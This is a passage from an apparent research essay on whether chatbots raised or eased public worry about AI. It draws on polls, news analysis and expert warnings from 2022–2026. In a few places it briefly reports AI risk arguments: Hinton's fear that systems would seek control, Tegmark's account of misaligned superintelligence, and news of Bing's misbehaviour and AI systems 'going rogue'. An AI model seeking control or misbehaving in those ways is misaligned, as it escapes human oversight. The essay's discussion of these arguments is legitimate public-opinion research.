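People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because they couldn't find the same spot twice. Grace called the poll "small and scrappy" and had not checked it carefully for errors. Its results are a good reason to distrust small changes in people's stated odds of extinction, including some of those at Harvard.

*Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read news about a more familiar danger, technology's impact on jobs. On average, this news also had only a small effect on their views about regulating AI, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and became more favourable to regulation. At Harvard, by contrast, newcomers responded most. People who know the technology, and even use AI every day, may still be unfamiliar with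 the arguments that it could cause a catastrophe.

Using ChatGPT made people in the British experiment less likely to see AI as a threat, while warnings tended to make people more worried, at least when presented without objections. The 10-point British effect and the 6-point Harvard effect can't be compared directly, because the first is a change in the share of people who agreed with a statement and the second is a change in people's average estimate of a probability. The British experiment also had a randomly chosen comparison group.

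The wake-up claim depends most on how using a chatbot affects a person's response to warnings about AI. Someone who has just watched a chatbot write a good email might find a warning more plausible, or less plausible because the chatbot was so helpful. Haslberger and colleagues proposed an experiment that would give people both hands-on use and information about AI's effects, which may conflict with what they have just seen. That would be closer to the spring of 2023, when many people were trying ChatGPT while scientists were warning about it.

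## What polls found before and after ChatGPT

National polls can show whether a population became more worried about AI, but not why. Polls from 2023 measure the combined effect of using chatbots, reading about AI in the news, hearing scientists' warnings and talking about AI at work, whereas an experiment can isolate the effect of using a chatbot. Few pollsters asked the same question before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs* notes that comparable data over many years is rare.

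### Pew's question about AI in daily life

Pew Research Center has asked American adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center (2026) lists all the results.

| Date of poll | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
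| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 poll began 12 days after ChatGPT came out, and the share of people who were more concerned than excited was one point higher than a year earlier. That share rose 14 points over the next eight months and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes since 2023 may be due to chance.

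Pew worded the question differently in 2021, first explaining that AI programs learn tasks that humans typically do and then asking about the use of those programs. This difference could have hidden a small real change between 2021 and December 2022. Pew has used the same wording since December 2022, so a wording change can't explain the 14-point jump.

The concerned group grew by 14 points, while the group that was equally concerned and excited shrank by 10 and the excited group by 5. This suggests that more people moved to concern from mixed feelings than from excitement, though the totals don't show how individuals' views changed.

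If the wake-up claim is right, concern should have risen once many people had tried a chatbot or heard about one. December 2022 was too early to test this, because in late January 2023, 40% of Americans still told Monmouth University's pollsters that they had not heard of products such as ChatGPT. The jump by August 2023 roughly fits this timing, but the release of GPT-4, the misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and several public warnings from scientists also came between the two polls.

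By February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots, yet concern was no higher than in the summer of 2023. If concern depended mainly on people's own use of chatbots, it should have kept rising as use spread. The pattern looks more like the effect of a single shock from ChatGPT.

The worry measured by Pew's question did not fall as people got used to polite assistants, contrary to a simple version of the reassurance claim. Worry might still have risen further if chatbots had been rude, since growing comfort with chatbots could have offset growing alarm about what AI can do. Pew's question also doesn't measure perceived control.

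### Opposite trends behind the plateau

The national total has hardly changed since 2023, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that age groups have moved in opposite directions.

| Age | More concerned, December 2022 | More concerned, summer 2023 | More concerned, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
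| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group in the months after ChatGPT's launch. It has since risen another 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Both groups had access to the same polite chatbots, so politeness alone can't explain why they diverged, and neither group's trend on its own shows how chatbots affected public concern.

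Worry about jobs probably explains some of the increase among young adults. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years rose from 61% to 73%, compared with a rise from 64% to 71% among all adults. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a steeper rise on a similar question, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Worry about job losses was therefore growing while Pew's general measure stayed flat.

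YouGov's figures also show a later rise in pessimism. The share of Americans who thought AI would have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and was 46% the following spring (YouGov, 2026). Pew's question might miss such a change, because someone who is already more concerned than excited would give the same answer after becoming convinced that AI will do harm.

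In YouGov's 2026 poll, 46% of respondents expected AI to be bad for society, but only 28% expected it to be bad for them personally. The British experiment of 2023 had found signs of a similar split.

### Surveys from before and after the launch

The Swiss survey had a longer gap between its two rounds and asked about more specific uses of AI. Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, including whether to grant a loan, how to diagnose a patient and whether to release a prisoner.

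Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of people who answered "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share who wanted only humans to decide, with no advice from an AI, rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. Most people still preferred humans and AI to decide together, though their share fell from 72% to 67%.

None of these decisions involves a chatbot, but by the second round, 96% of participants had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Their opinion of chatbots may therefore have affected how they felt about AI in banks and prisons. Baumann and colleagues suspect that news about AI's mistakes and biases had a large influence, but acknowledge that they can't identify the cause from their survey. University graduates' views stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical.

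The survey provides almost no information about catastrophic risk because participants were told in the introduction to think of AI systems already in use and their obvious further developments, not "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence" such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

Two American surveys did ask about more advanced AI. *What does the American public really think of AI*, from Stony Brook University, reports surveys by the sociologist Jason Jones and the computer scientist Steven Skiena of nearly 500 adults in March 2021 and nearly 500 others in April 2023. They asked whether it is possible to build AGI, which they defined as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. In 2023 people believed more strongly that AGI is possible, and were more opposed to giving it the same rights as a human. They were weakly in favour of building AGI in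 both years, with no significant change.

These results fit only part of the wake-up claim. People came to think powerful AI was more achievable, but they did not become more opposed to it. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because Jones and Skiena recruited participants differently in the two years. Google closed the survey service they had used in 2021, so in 2023 they used Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. Prolific users may know more about technology than the general public does.

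The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to AI and animals, asked 1,232 American adults 86 questions in November and December 2021, and asked another 1,169 the same questions between April and June 2023. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Concern over AI increasing since emergence of ChatGPT*, people in 2023 saw AI as significantly more threatening and were more supportive of banning technology that might make AI sentient. They also attributed more of a mind to AI and cared more about its moral treatment. On average, perceived threat rose along with the perception of a mind, when it should have fallen if seeing a character behind the text put people at ease. However, the same individuals may not have changed in both ways.

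The comparison covering the longest period comes from Monmouth University Poll (2023), which interviewed 805 adults by telephone in late January 2023 and compared their answers with those of 1,005 adults in April 2015. The share who were at least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who were very worried from 16% to 25%. Expectations about jobs and the economy hardly changed, with 72% expecting thinking machines to hurt them in 2015 and 73% in 2023. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good was also stable, at 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023.

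The 11-point rise in existential worry is too large to be sampling error, even though the 2023 poll had a margin of 5.7 points. But it could have happened at any time over nearly eight years, most of which came before ChatGPT. People who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing, which would be surprising if news of ChatGPT had already caused the rise. Pessimism about AI also predates ChatGPT by decades. When another company asked Americans the same question about harm and good in 1987, 39% expected more harm than good.

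### Worry about extinction since 2023

Two organisations have repeatedly measured American views on AI and human extinction since ChatGPT came out. YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth, and the table combines those who are "very" and "somewhat" concerned. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of such risks, asks people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers without prompting.

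| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | Name AI unprompted as a cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | – | 7% |
| April 2023 | 46% | 12% |
| April 2024 | – | 15% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | – |
| March 2025 | 37% | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | – |
| December 2025 | – | 24% |
| 2026 | – | 34% |

The best support the polls offer for the reassurance claim is the drop in YouGov's figure for worry about extinction, from 46% to 36% (the latter reported by MarketingProfs). The figure fell over about 20 months in which people got used to chatbots, while Pew's measure of general concern stayed level.

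Another plausible explanation is that concern was unusually high in April 2023 and then faded with the news. YouGov took that month's readings soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a widely publicised letter calling for a pause in some AI development. Concern also rose again, to 43% by June 2025, though the chatbots ordinary people used were still polite. YouGov has no reading on this question from before ChatGPT, so even the low of 36% might be higher than the 2022 level.

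The Observatory's question is closer to a measure of salience, since someone can name AI as her third guess without worrying about it. The share naming AI has risen throughout. In its report on the first two rounds, Existential Risk Observatory said the first increase, from 6.9% to 12.3%, might be due to the surge in news coverage of ChatGPT. That would support the wake-up claim, but 19 of the 27 points gained since 2022 came after April 2024, when ChatGPT was no longer new. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* suggests that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI and from news about AI systems going rogue in the summer of 2026.

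Each survey had only about 300 participants, all recruited through Prolific. If the samples were random, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance, but the other three rises would be larger than chance usually produces. The Observatory calls its method rough because some participants gave careless or contradictory answers. The direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages, and the Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

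### How the question changes the answer

The share of Americans who reported fearing extinction from AI varied widely with the question pollsters asked. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% agreed that AI threatens humanity's future, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future*. In YouGov's polls that April, 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three possible causes of extinction from a list, 16% chose robots or AI, while 55% chose nuclear war.

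The Reuters/Ipsos wording is vaguer, since AI could threaten humanity's future without killing everyone. Asking whether people are concerned also produces high numbers almost whatever the danger. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 people about nine possible causes of extinction, and a quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. Only 43% were concerned about the human race ending, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. This is odd, because a person worried about one cause of extinction should be at least as worried about extinction in general. Naming a specific cause seems to make the danger easier to imagine, which probably raises the figure for AI as well.

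Small changes in wording sometimes make little difference. In the same poll, YouGov randomly assigned people to three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the technology leaders' fears, and 60% with both those fears and the critics' reply. In both of YouGov's polls that month, 46% of respondents were concerned about extinction, even though only the first poll asked about it straight after mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity".

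Letting people answer in their own words has a larger effect. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to list three likely causes of human extinction within 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% chose AI.

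The gap is more striking because other risks did worse with a list. Without one, 58% of people named climate change, but only 38% chose it from the list, partly because most people gave three answers in their own words but chose only about two from the list. Rethink Priorities suggested that many people find extinction from AI plausible once somebody mentions it but don't think of it themselves. Others may think of it but worry about looking silly if they say it. A chatbot could change either group's answers, by bringing AI to mind or by making the danger respectable to talk about, without changing how likely anyone thinks extinction is.

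Polls that ask for a percentage have a different problem, because the typical answer can depend on whether one reports the median or the most common response. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

Polls can disagree even on whether older or younger people worry more about AI. Monmouth found that 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried about AI threatening the human race, compared with 46% of those under 35. Less than three months later, YouGov found that 60% of people under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Monmouth polled by telephone, whereas YouGov used an opt-in online panel, and their questions were worded differently. The disagreement is a good reason not to combine figures from different pollsters into a single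 trend.

### A serious danger but a low priority

Many Americans who think AI could end humanity do not treat it as a top political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two.

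Some of these voters may expect extinction in the distant future, or believe that politicians can't prevent it. Others may have answered without much thought. In any of these cases, concern about extinction puts less pressure on politicians than the 27% suggests.

More people worry about everyday harms than about extinction. In a YouGov poll about technology in general, 84% of Americans were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues from evidence of this kind that talking to people directly about extinction is unlikely to build a movement for safer AI. Otto, who reported the Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 survey, also thought that majority support for regulation aimed at extinction, rather than job losses, was still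 unlikely, even though awareness was rising.

### Belief in human control

Pollsters have measured perceived control of AI much less often than worry about it. The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey included one of the few direct questions, and found that 27% of Americans trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of current and future versions. It also found that 23% trusted AI companies to put safety before profits. IT Brief New Zealand reports that 26% did not trust creators to keep control and 27% were unsure. Together with the 27% who did trust them, these figures leave out a fifth of the sample, so one of them may be a misprint.

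Such a low level doesn't fit well with the claim that chatbots reassured people, but without a figure from 2021 nobody can tell whether chatbots had raised or lowered that level.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 59% did. It then sorted the reasons that people who disagreed had given in their own words. Only 8.8% of these people mentioned that AI would be under human control, while 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and a larger group thought other problems were more urgent. People don't list every belief they hold, so more than 8.8% may have assumed that humans would stay in control, but this was not the main reason most of them gave for being unconcerned.

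After more than three years of polite chatbots, most Americans do not trust AI to make ethical decisions, either. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 64% trusted it not much or not at all to do so, while 23% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount. More people, 47%, trusted it to provide accurate information. YouGov also found that 58% thought AI was worse than professionals at making complex ethical decisions.

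These answers are evidence against the idea that most people assume a polite chatbot has good values, although the answers don't measure perceived control directly.

### Countries where worry stayed low

Americans are among the people most worried about AI, and not every country has reacted to chatbots as they have. Longterm Wiki's *Public Opinion & Awareness*, a compilation of surveys, cites a 2025 international study by Pew in which 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI. The American figure that year was 50%. Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were also among the most concerned countries. The compilation also cites a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

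These figures are second-hand, and the compilation contains at least one error, since it credits the Existential Risk Observatory's American series to Rethink Priorities. The compilation's overall findings agree with the review by Dreksler and colleagues, who found that people in China and India were often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain.

South Korea is the more useful comparison for the wake-up claim because it is a rich country where people widely use the same chatbots as Americans. If encountering a capable chatbot were enough to cause alarm, South Koreans should be far more alarmed than they are. China is harder to compare because people there mostly use Chinese chatbots, and because people can trust AI and still worry about it.

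The comparison also counts against the reassurance claim. The assistants that Americans use are as courteous as the ones South Koreans use, yet Americans worry roughly three times as much. Something else must account for most of the difference, such as people's expectations about jobs and growth, their trust in companies and governments, or how journalists write about AI.

However, a single international poll shows how worried people in each country are, not how much ChatGPT changed their views. If concern in South Korea had been 8% in 2021 (an invented figure), it would have doubled by 2025, a larger proportional rise than in the United States. Dreksler and colleagues caution against generalising from American and British findings to other countries. Finding out whether ChatGPT had similar effects elsewhere would require surveys that began before its launch.

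The Swiss survey did begin before the launch. French-speaking participants were less accepting of AI than German speakers in both rounds, and their acceptance of AI in medical decisions fell significantly between rounds. ChatGPT became available to both groups at the same time and behaved the same way with both. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the different trends may partly come from how French- and German-language media presented AI, though they did not analyse the coverage.

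## News coverage and expert warnings in 2023

Journalists covered AI heavily between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when American concern about it jumped. The early stories were about school essays, and later ones reported that prominent scientists feared AI could cause human extinction. If the wake-up claim is right, ChatGPT should have helped prompt the scientists' warnings, or at least made people more willing to listen to them. But the reasons the scientists gave at the time were mostly about things other than ChatGPT.

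### Essays, exams and a commercial race

Chatbots made headlines before ChatGPT came out. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient, and compared it to an eight-year-old who happened to know physics. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) credit this story with showing the public how much language models had improved. People who tried ChatGPT that winter may well have remembered the story.

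Many of the first stories about ChatGPT concerned cheating. The Atlantic declared the college essay dead on 6 December 2022, and a month later the Washington Post reported that New York City was blocking ChatGPT in its schools. According to Columbia Journalism Review, online news sites did not cover ChatGPT significantly until about two months after its release. By then BuzzFeed had announced plans to use it for content, Microsoft was building a chatbot into Bing, and Google was announcing one of its own. ChatGPT had attracted a million users within days of its release, so editors seem to have responded at least as much to the race between large companies as to the chatbot.

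Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors date the turn towards catastrophe in news coverage to 16 February 2023, when the New York Times published a columnist's unsettling conversation with Bing's chatbot. The Daily Star, a British tabloid, had already warned on 26 January that humans "could go extinct" at the hands of superhuman robots. The subject spread to more respected outlets in the spring, and Time's issue of 12 June had "The End of Humanity" on its cover.

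### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that labs and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to a pause. The open letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. When Fortune (2023) covered it a week later, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture.

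The letter never mentions ChatGPT. It cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper about early experiments with the same model to support the claim that AI was "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute also based the case for a pause on GPT-4's system card, in which OpenAI described the model's risks. The institute argued that no single company could find and reduce all of them. OpenAI had written that independent review before training future systems might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that "that point is now".

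Of the 12 works that the letter cites on AI's "profound risks", 11 came out before ChatGPT, including Carlsmith's report on AI catastrophe. The signatories combined these older arguments with new evidence of what AI could do, which broadly fits the wake-up claim. But this evidence came from technical papers on GPT-4, and none of it depended on the experience of chatting with ChatGPT.

ChatGPT probably contributed to the letter's other complaint, that AI labs were in an "out-of-control race". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that rival companies had rushed to launch similar products after ChatGPT came out. But the signatories did not ask anyone to withdraw a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that a pause would not cover the use of systems already on the market, so supporters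 could keep using ChatGPT.

### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He resigned from Google on 31 March 2023, according to the New Statesman, and the New York Times broke the news on 1 May. Two days later he told a technology conference that he was "sounding the alarm", Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

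In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), Hinton said that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had assumed that brains were better than digital intelligence. When Lazarus asked what had changed his mind, Hinton named PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. This shocked him and led him to think that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence.

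Hinton's reasons for concern applied whether or not a chatbot was polite. His main argument was that computers can share what they learn much faster than people can. Thousands of copies of one model can run at once, and what one copy learns can be passed to the others immediately, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it to someone else slowly and painfully. Hinton also said that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. He feared that people would let such systems set their own intermediate goals, and that the systems would soon find that gaining more control helps with almost any goal.

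Hinton gave different accounts of the timing. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views, but he told Time (2023) that he had a "slow eureka moment" over the course of February. That was after ChatGPT's launch and before GPT-4's, so ChatGPT could have contributed to the change, but GPT-4 can't have started it. In its paraphrase of a talk he gave later that year, the University of Toronto listed ChatGPT and PaLM among the advances that had alarmed him. When Lazarus asked him directly, he chose the joke as his example.

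Hinton referred to ChatGPT more directly when he explained why AI would be hard to slow down. He said Google had built chatbots long before and had responsibly kept them to itself, which it could do because it was the leader. Once Microsoft had ChatGPT, he said, Google had "no choice" but to release its own. He saw no chance of a pause because he thought China would not stop if the West did.

Geoffrey Hinton told Lazarus that he left Google because he found technical work harder at 75, because he wanted to praise the company's conduct without seeming biased, and because people who work for an organisation censor themselves. Newspaper readers could easily have mistaken his departure for a protest against Google.

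### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed, including Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

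This text doesn't mention ChatGPT either, and nor does the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which attributes the danger to "advanced, future AI systems". Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, compared AI to pandemics, which few people had worried about before COVID-19. He argued that it was not too early to set up institutions that could prevent a similar surprise.

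Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it difficult to speak up about AI's most severe risks. The centre first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached the major labs, where some employees signed it. Hendrycks kept it short so that people who disagreed about the details, or about what to do, could still sign.

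According to Hendrycks, many signatories had been worried for some time, and in May 2023 they became willing to say so in public. ChatGPT may have made this easier by giving them an audience that no longer found the subject absurd, though Hendrycks did not offer that explanation in the press release or in the remarks Roose quoted. Roose observed that AI leaders' warnings had become more urgent as millions of people took up chatbots and the technology improved.

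Public opinion also influenced the experts' message. The press release presents the statement as affirming "growing public sentiment" and cites the Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. Many Americans had already told pollsters they were worried before the experts spoke, so the experts' warnings can't fully explain the jump in concern that Pew found.

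### How much of the news concerned catastrophe

A few famous headlines can misrepresent what most articles were about. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) used software to group 24,827 articles on generative AI by topic, then checked the themes by hand. The articles were published around the world between January 2018 and November 2023. The main topics were business, companies' development of the technology, regulation and security, and education. Coverage spiked around major AI releases and policy discussions, and its tone was mostly neutral to positive.

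Catastrophe is not one of those four topics, which suggests that it received less coverage than business or education. Articles about the pause letter and the extinction statement probably fell mostly under regulation and security, together with stories about privacy and copyright, so the topics don't show what share of the news dealt with extinction. Jobs and bias are not separate topics either.

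A cruder count gives a similar result. A researcher writing for a University of Nottingham blog searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for English-language articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found just over 2,000 since 2005. Dutch researchers later found about as many articles mentioning ChatGPT in only 11 Dutch newspapers and news sites over ten months. "Existential risk" is a specialists' phrase, so the first count missed articles that only used other wording, such as that AI might "wipe out humanity", and the true number is higher. The Nottingham researcher also found that interest had begun to rise around 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

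Readers did not follow up the warnings in large numbers either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which recommends that campaigners talk about jobs and children instead, reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and an international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. People may have used other search terms or read the news without looking anything up.

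### What Dutch readers took from the news

To find out whether coverage changed people's minds, researchers need to know what each person was likely to have read. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) combined repeated surveys of the same Dutch adults with 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT, published between January and October 2023.

The researchers first asked people how many days a week they read each of the 11 outlets. For every round of the survey, they multiplied that number by how many articles about ChatGPT the outlet had run in the previous four weeks, then added up each person's scores for all the outlets. Someone who read an outlet five days a week when it had run 20 such articles scored 100 for that outlet.

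They also measured tone, using software to label each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. An article's score was the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones, so an article with three positive, two neutral and five negative sentences would score −0.2. They then multiplied exposure by tone to estimate roughly how favourable a picture of ChatGPT each person had probably seen.

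| Survey answers | Jan–Feb 2023 | Mar–Apr 2023 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Sep–Oct 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Effect on society, from 1 (none) to 7 (large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Effect on society, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

News exposure helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the researchers' model predicted that 54% of those with high news exposure (one standard deviation above average) would hear of it by the next survey round, compared with 45% of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below). But the amount of favourable or unfavourable coverage people had probably seen did not predict whether they later thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. This held after the researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers, age, education and general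 optimism about technology.

Average opinion was slightly negative throughout. It was lowest in March and April, when GPT-4 and the pause letter were in the news, and had recovered by the summer. The dip may partly reflect a change in who answered, because the researchers asked these questions only of people who had heard of ChatGPT, and many more had by the second round. After accounting for earlier answers, Dubèl and colleagues found a slight trend towards more positive views.

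This is good evidence that the tone of ordinary coverage did not drive opinion of ChatGPT in the Netherlands, but weaker evidence about warnings of catastrophe. The software scored only sentences that named ChatGPT, so it might have counted an alarming article about the pause letter as neutral. If the article, like the letter itself, never mentioned ChatGPT, it might have been missing altogether. Reading habits are also a poor guide to which articles a person read.

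In the Dutch results, salience was separate from concern. News coverage helped make ChatGPT widely known, but people seem to have formed their opinion of it in other ways.

### Was it a panic?

Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors think the coverage of AI in 2023 was a "technopanic", an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They accept that AI can do real harm and that many of its critics are level-headed. But they argue that newspapers competed to print the most outlandish claims, and that this pushed politicians towards rules that would stifle useful inventions. They see signs of panic in religious language about the end times, constant references to films such as *The Terminator*, and demands for sweeping controls with no mention of the drawbacks.

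Their best example is an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI. He argued that a pause was not enough and that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They also quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who wrote that a superintelligent AI would probably drive humanity extinct because it was competent and had the wrong goals, without being evil or conscious. This summarises the alignment problem, and whether it is scaremongering depends on whether it is true.

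Dubèl and colleagues list disproportion among the defining features of a moral panic, so a critic who calls the fear of AI a moral panic has to show that the danger is smaller than people fear. Intense coverage can't show this, since a real emergency would attract it too. Some of the people giving warnings were also open about how little they knew. When Lazarus pressed him for the odds of disaster, Hinton said that someone who faces two possibilities and understands very little about them should say 50%, and called this reasoning "very sloppy".

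Weiss-Blatt and colleagues chose striking examples and did not count typical articles. The Dutch researchers did count them, and found that attention to ChatGPT rose and then declined, while the share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones grew. They had expected a panic, with more attention and harsher coverage as the months passed. They suggest that journalists may have learned to report on new technology more calmly, or that a panic might come later, once more children use chatbots. Dutch newspapers may also be more restrained than American or British ones.

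Some people suspected the companies' motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. Calling a product dangerous also advertises that it is powerful, which could explain why some chief executives signed, but not why Hinton signed after leaving the industry, or why professors who study pandemics and nuclear weapons did.

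### Was it a distraction?

Other critics worried less that the warnings were exaggerated than that they might distract from other problems. Reuters reported on 31 March 2023 that critics accused the Future of Life Institute of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of more immediate problems, and that experts whose research the pause letter cited had disowned the letter. The first work on the letter's reference list was a well-known paper about the harms of large language models, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others.

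The letter covers present concerns as well as the distant future. Its signatories first ask whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and automate away all jobs, and then ask about losing control of civilisation. Hendrycks likewise said that people should deal with misinformation and malicious use at the same time as the risk of extinction. But readers have limited attention, and it is unclear whether they would respond to both kinds of warning.

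Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them much more. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study by campaigners, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best.

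These studies measured ordinary readers' concerns after brief exposure. A newspaper's front page and a legislature's calendar can fit fewer subjects than a person can worry about, so a warning about extinction could displace other subjects there even if readers still cared about those subjects just as much.

### Whether journalists treated politeness as proof of safety

None of the prominent coverage described here argued that AI was under control because chatbots behaved well. The early articles treated ChatGPT as a threat to homework, and the widely reported pause letter said that nobody, "not even their creators", could reliably control the new systems. Sceptics did tell readers not to fear extinction, but the ones Roose described thought AI was too immature to be that dangerous and made no claim about its character.

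Journalists could still have reassured people without arguing that a chatbot's good manners were a sign of safety. Xian and colleagues found that articles about business were more positive than the rest, and a reader who sees many stories about helpful office assistants may come to see AI as harmless. Neither the topics in that study nor the Dutch tone scores would identify articles that did make the argument, so nobody can tell from these studies how common they were.

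Hinton came close to warning that well-behaved chatbots make people less worried about AI. He told Lazarus that it was as if aliens had landed and people had not quite realised it "because they speak very good English". But he was talking about fluency, which a rude chatbot can also have, and he offered no evidence that it had made anyone less worried.

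## What governments did in 2023 and what prompted them

According to the wake-up claim, chatbots eventually led governments to act on AI. Many governments acted in 2023, and their officials gave reasons in speeches, official documents and, in Australia, an internal briefing that journalists later obtained. Politicians choose their reasons partly to please an audience, so these statements can't prove what caused a decision, but they show which harms officials had in mind and whether they connected those harms with ChatGPT.

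The table groups the main government actions by the kind of risk they addressed. AI help with making biological weapons counts as a catastrophic risk because such weapons could cause mass death, although the danger comes from people misusing AI rather than from AI escaping human control.

| Date in 2023 | Act | Risks it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Australian briefing on ChatGPT | Other harms |
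| 29 March | British white paper on regulating AI | Other harms |
| Spring | Italy's temporary block of ChatGPT | Other harms |
| April | China's draft rules on generative AI | Other harms |
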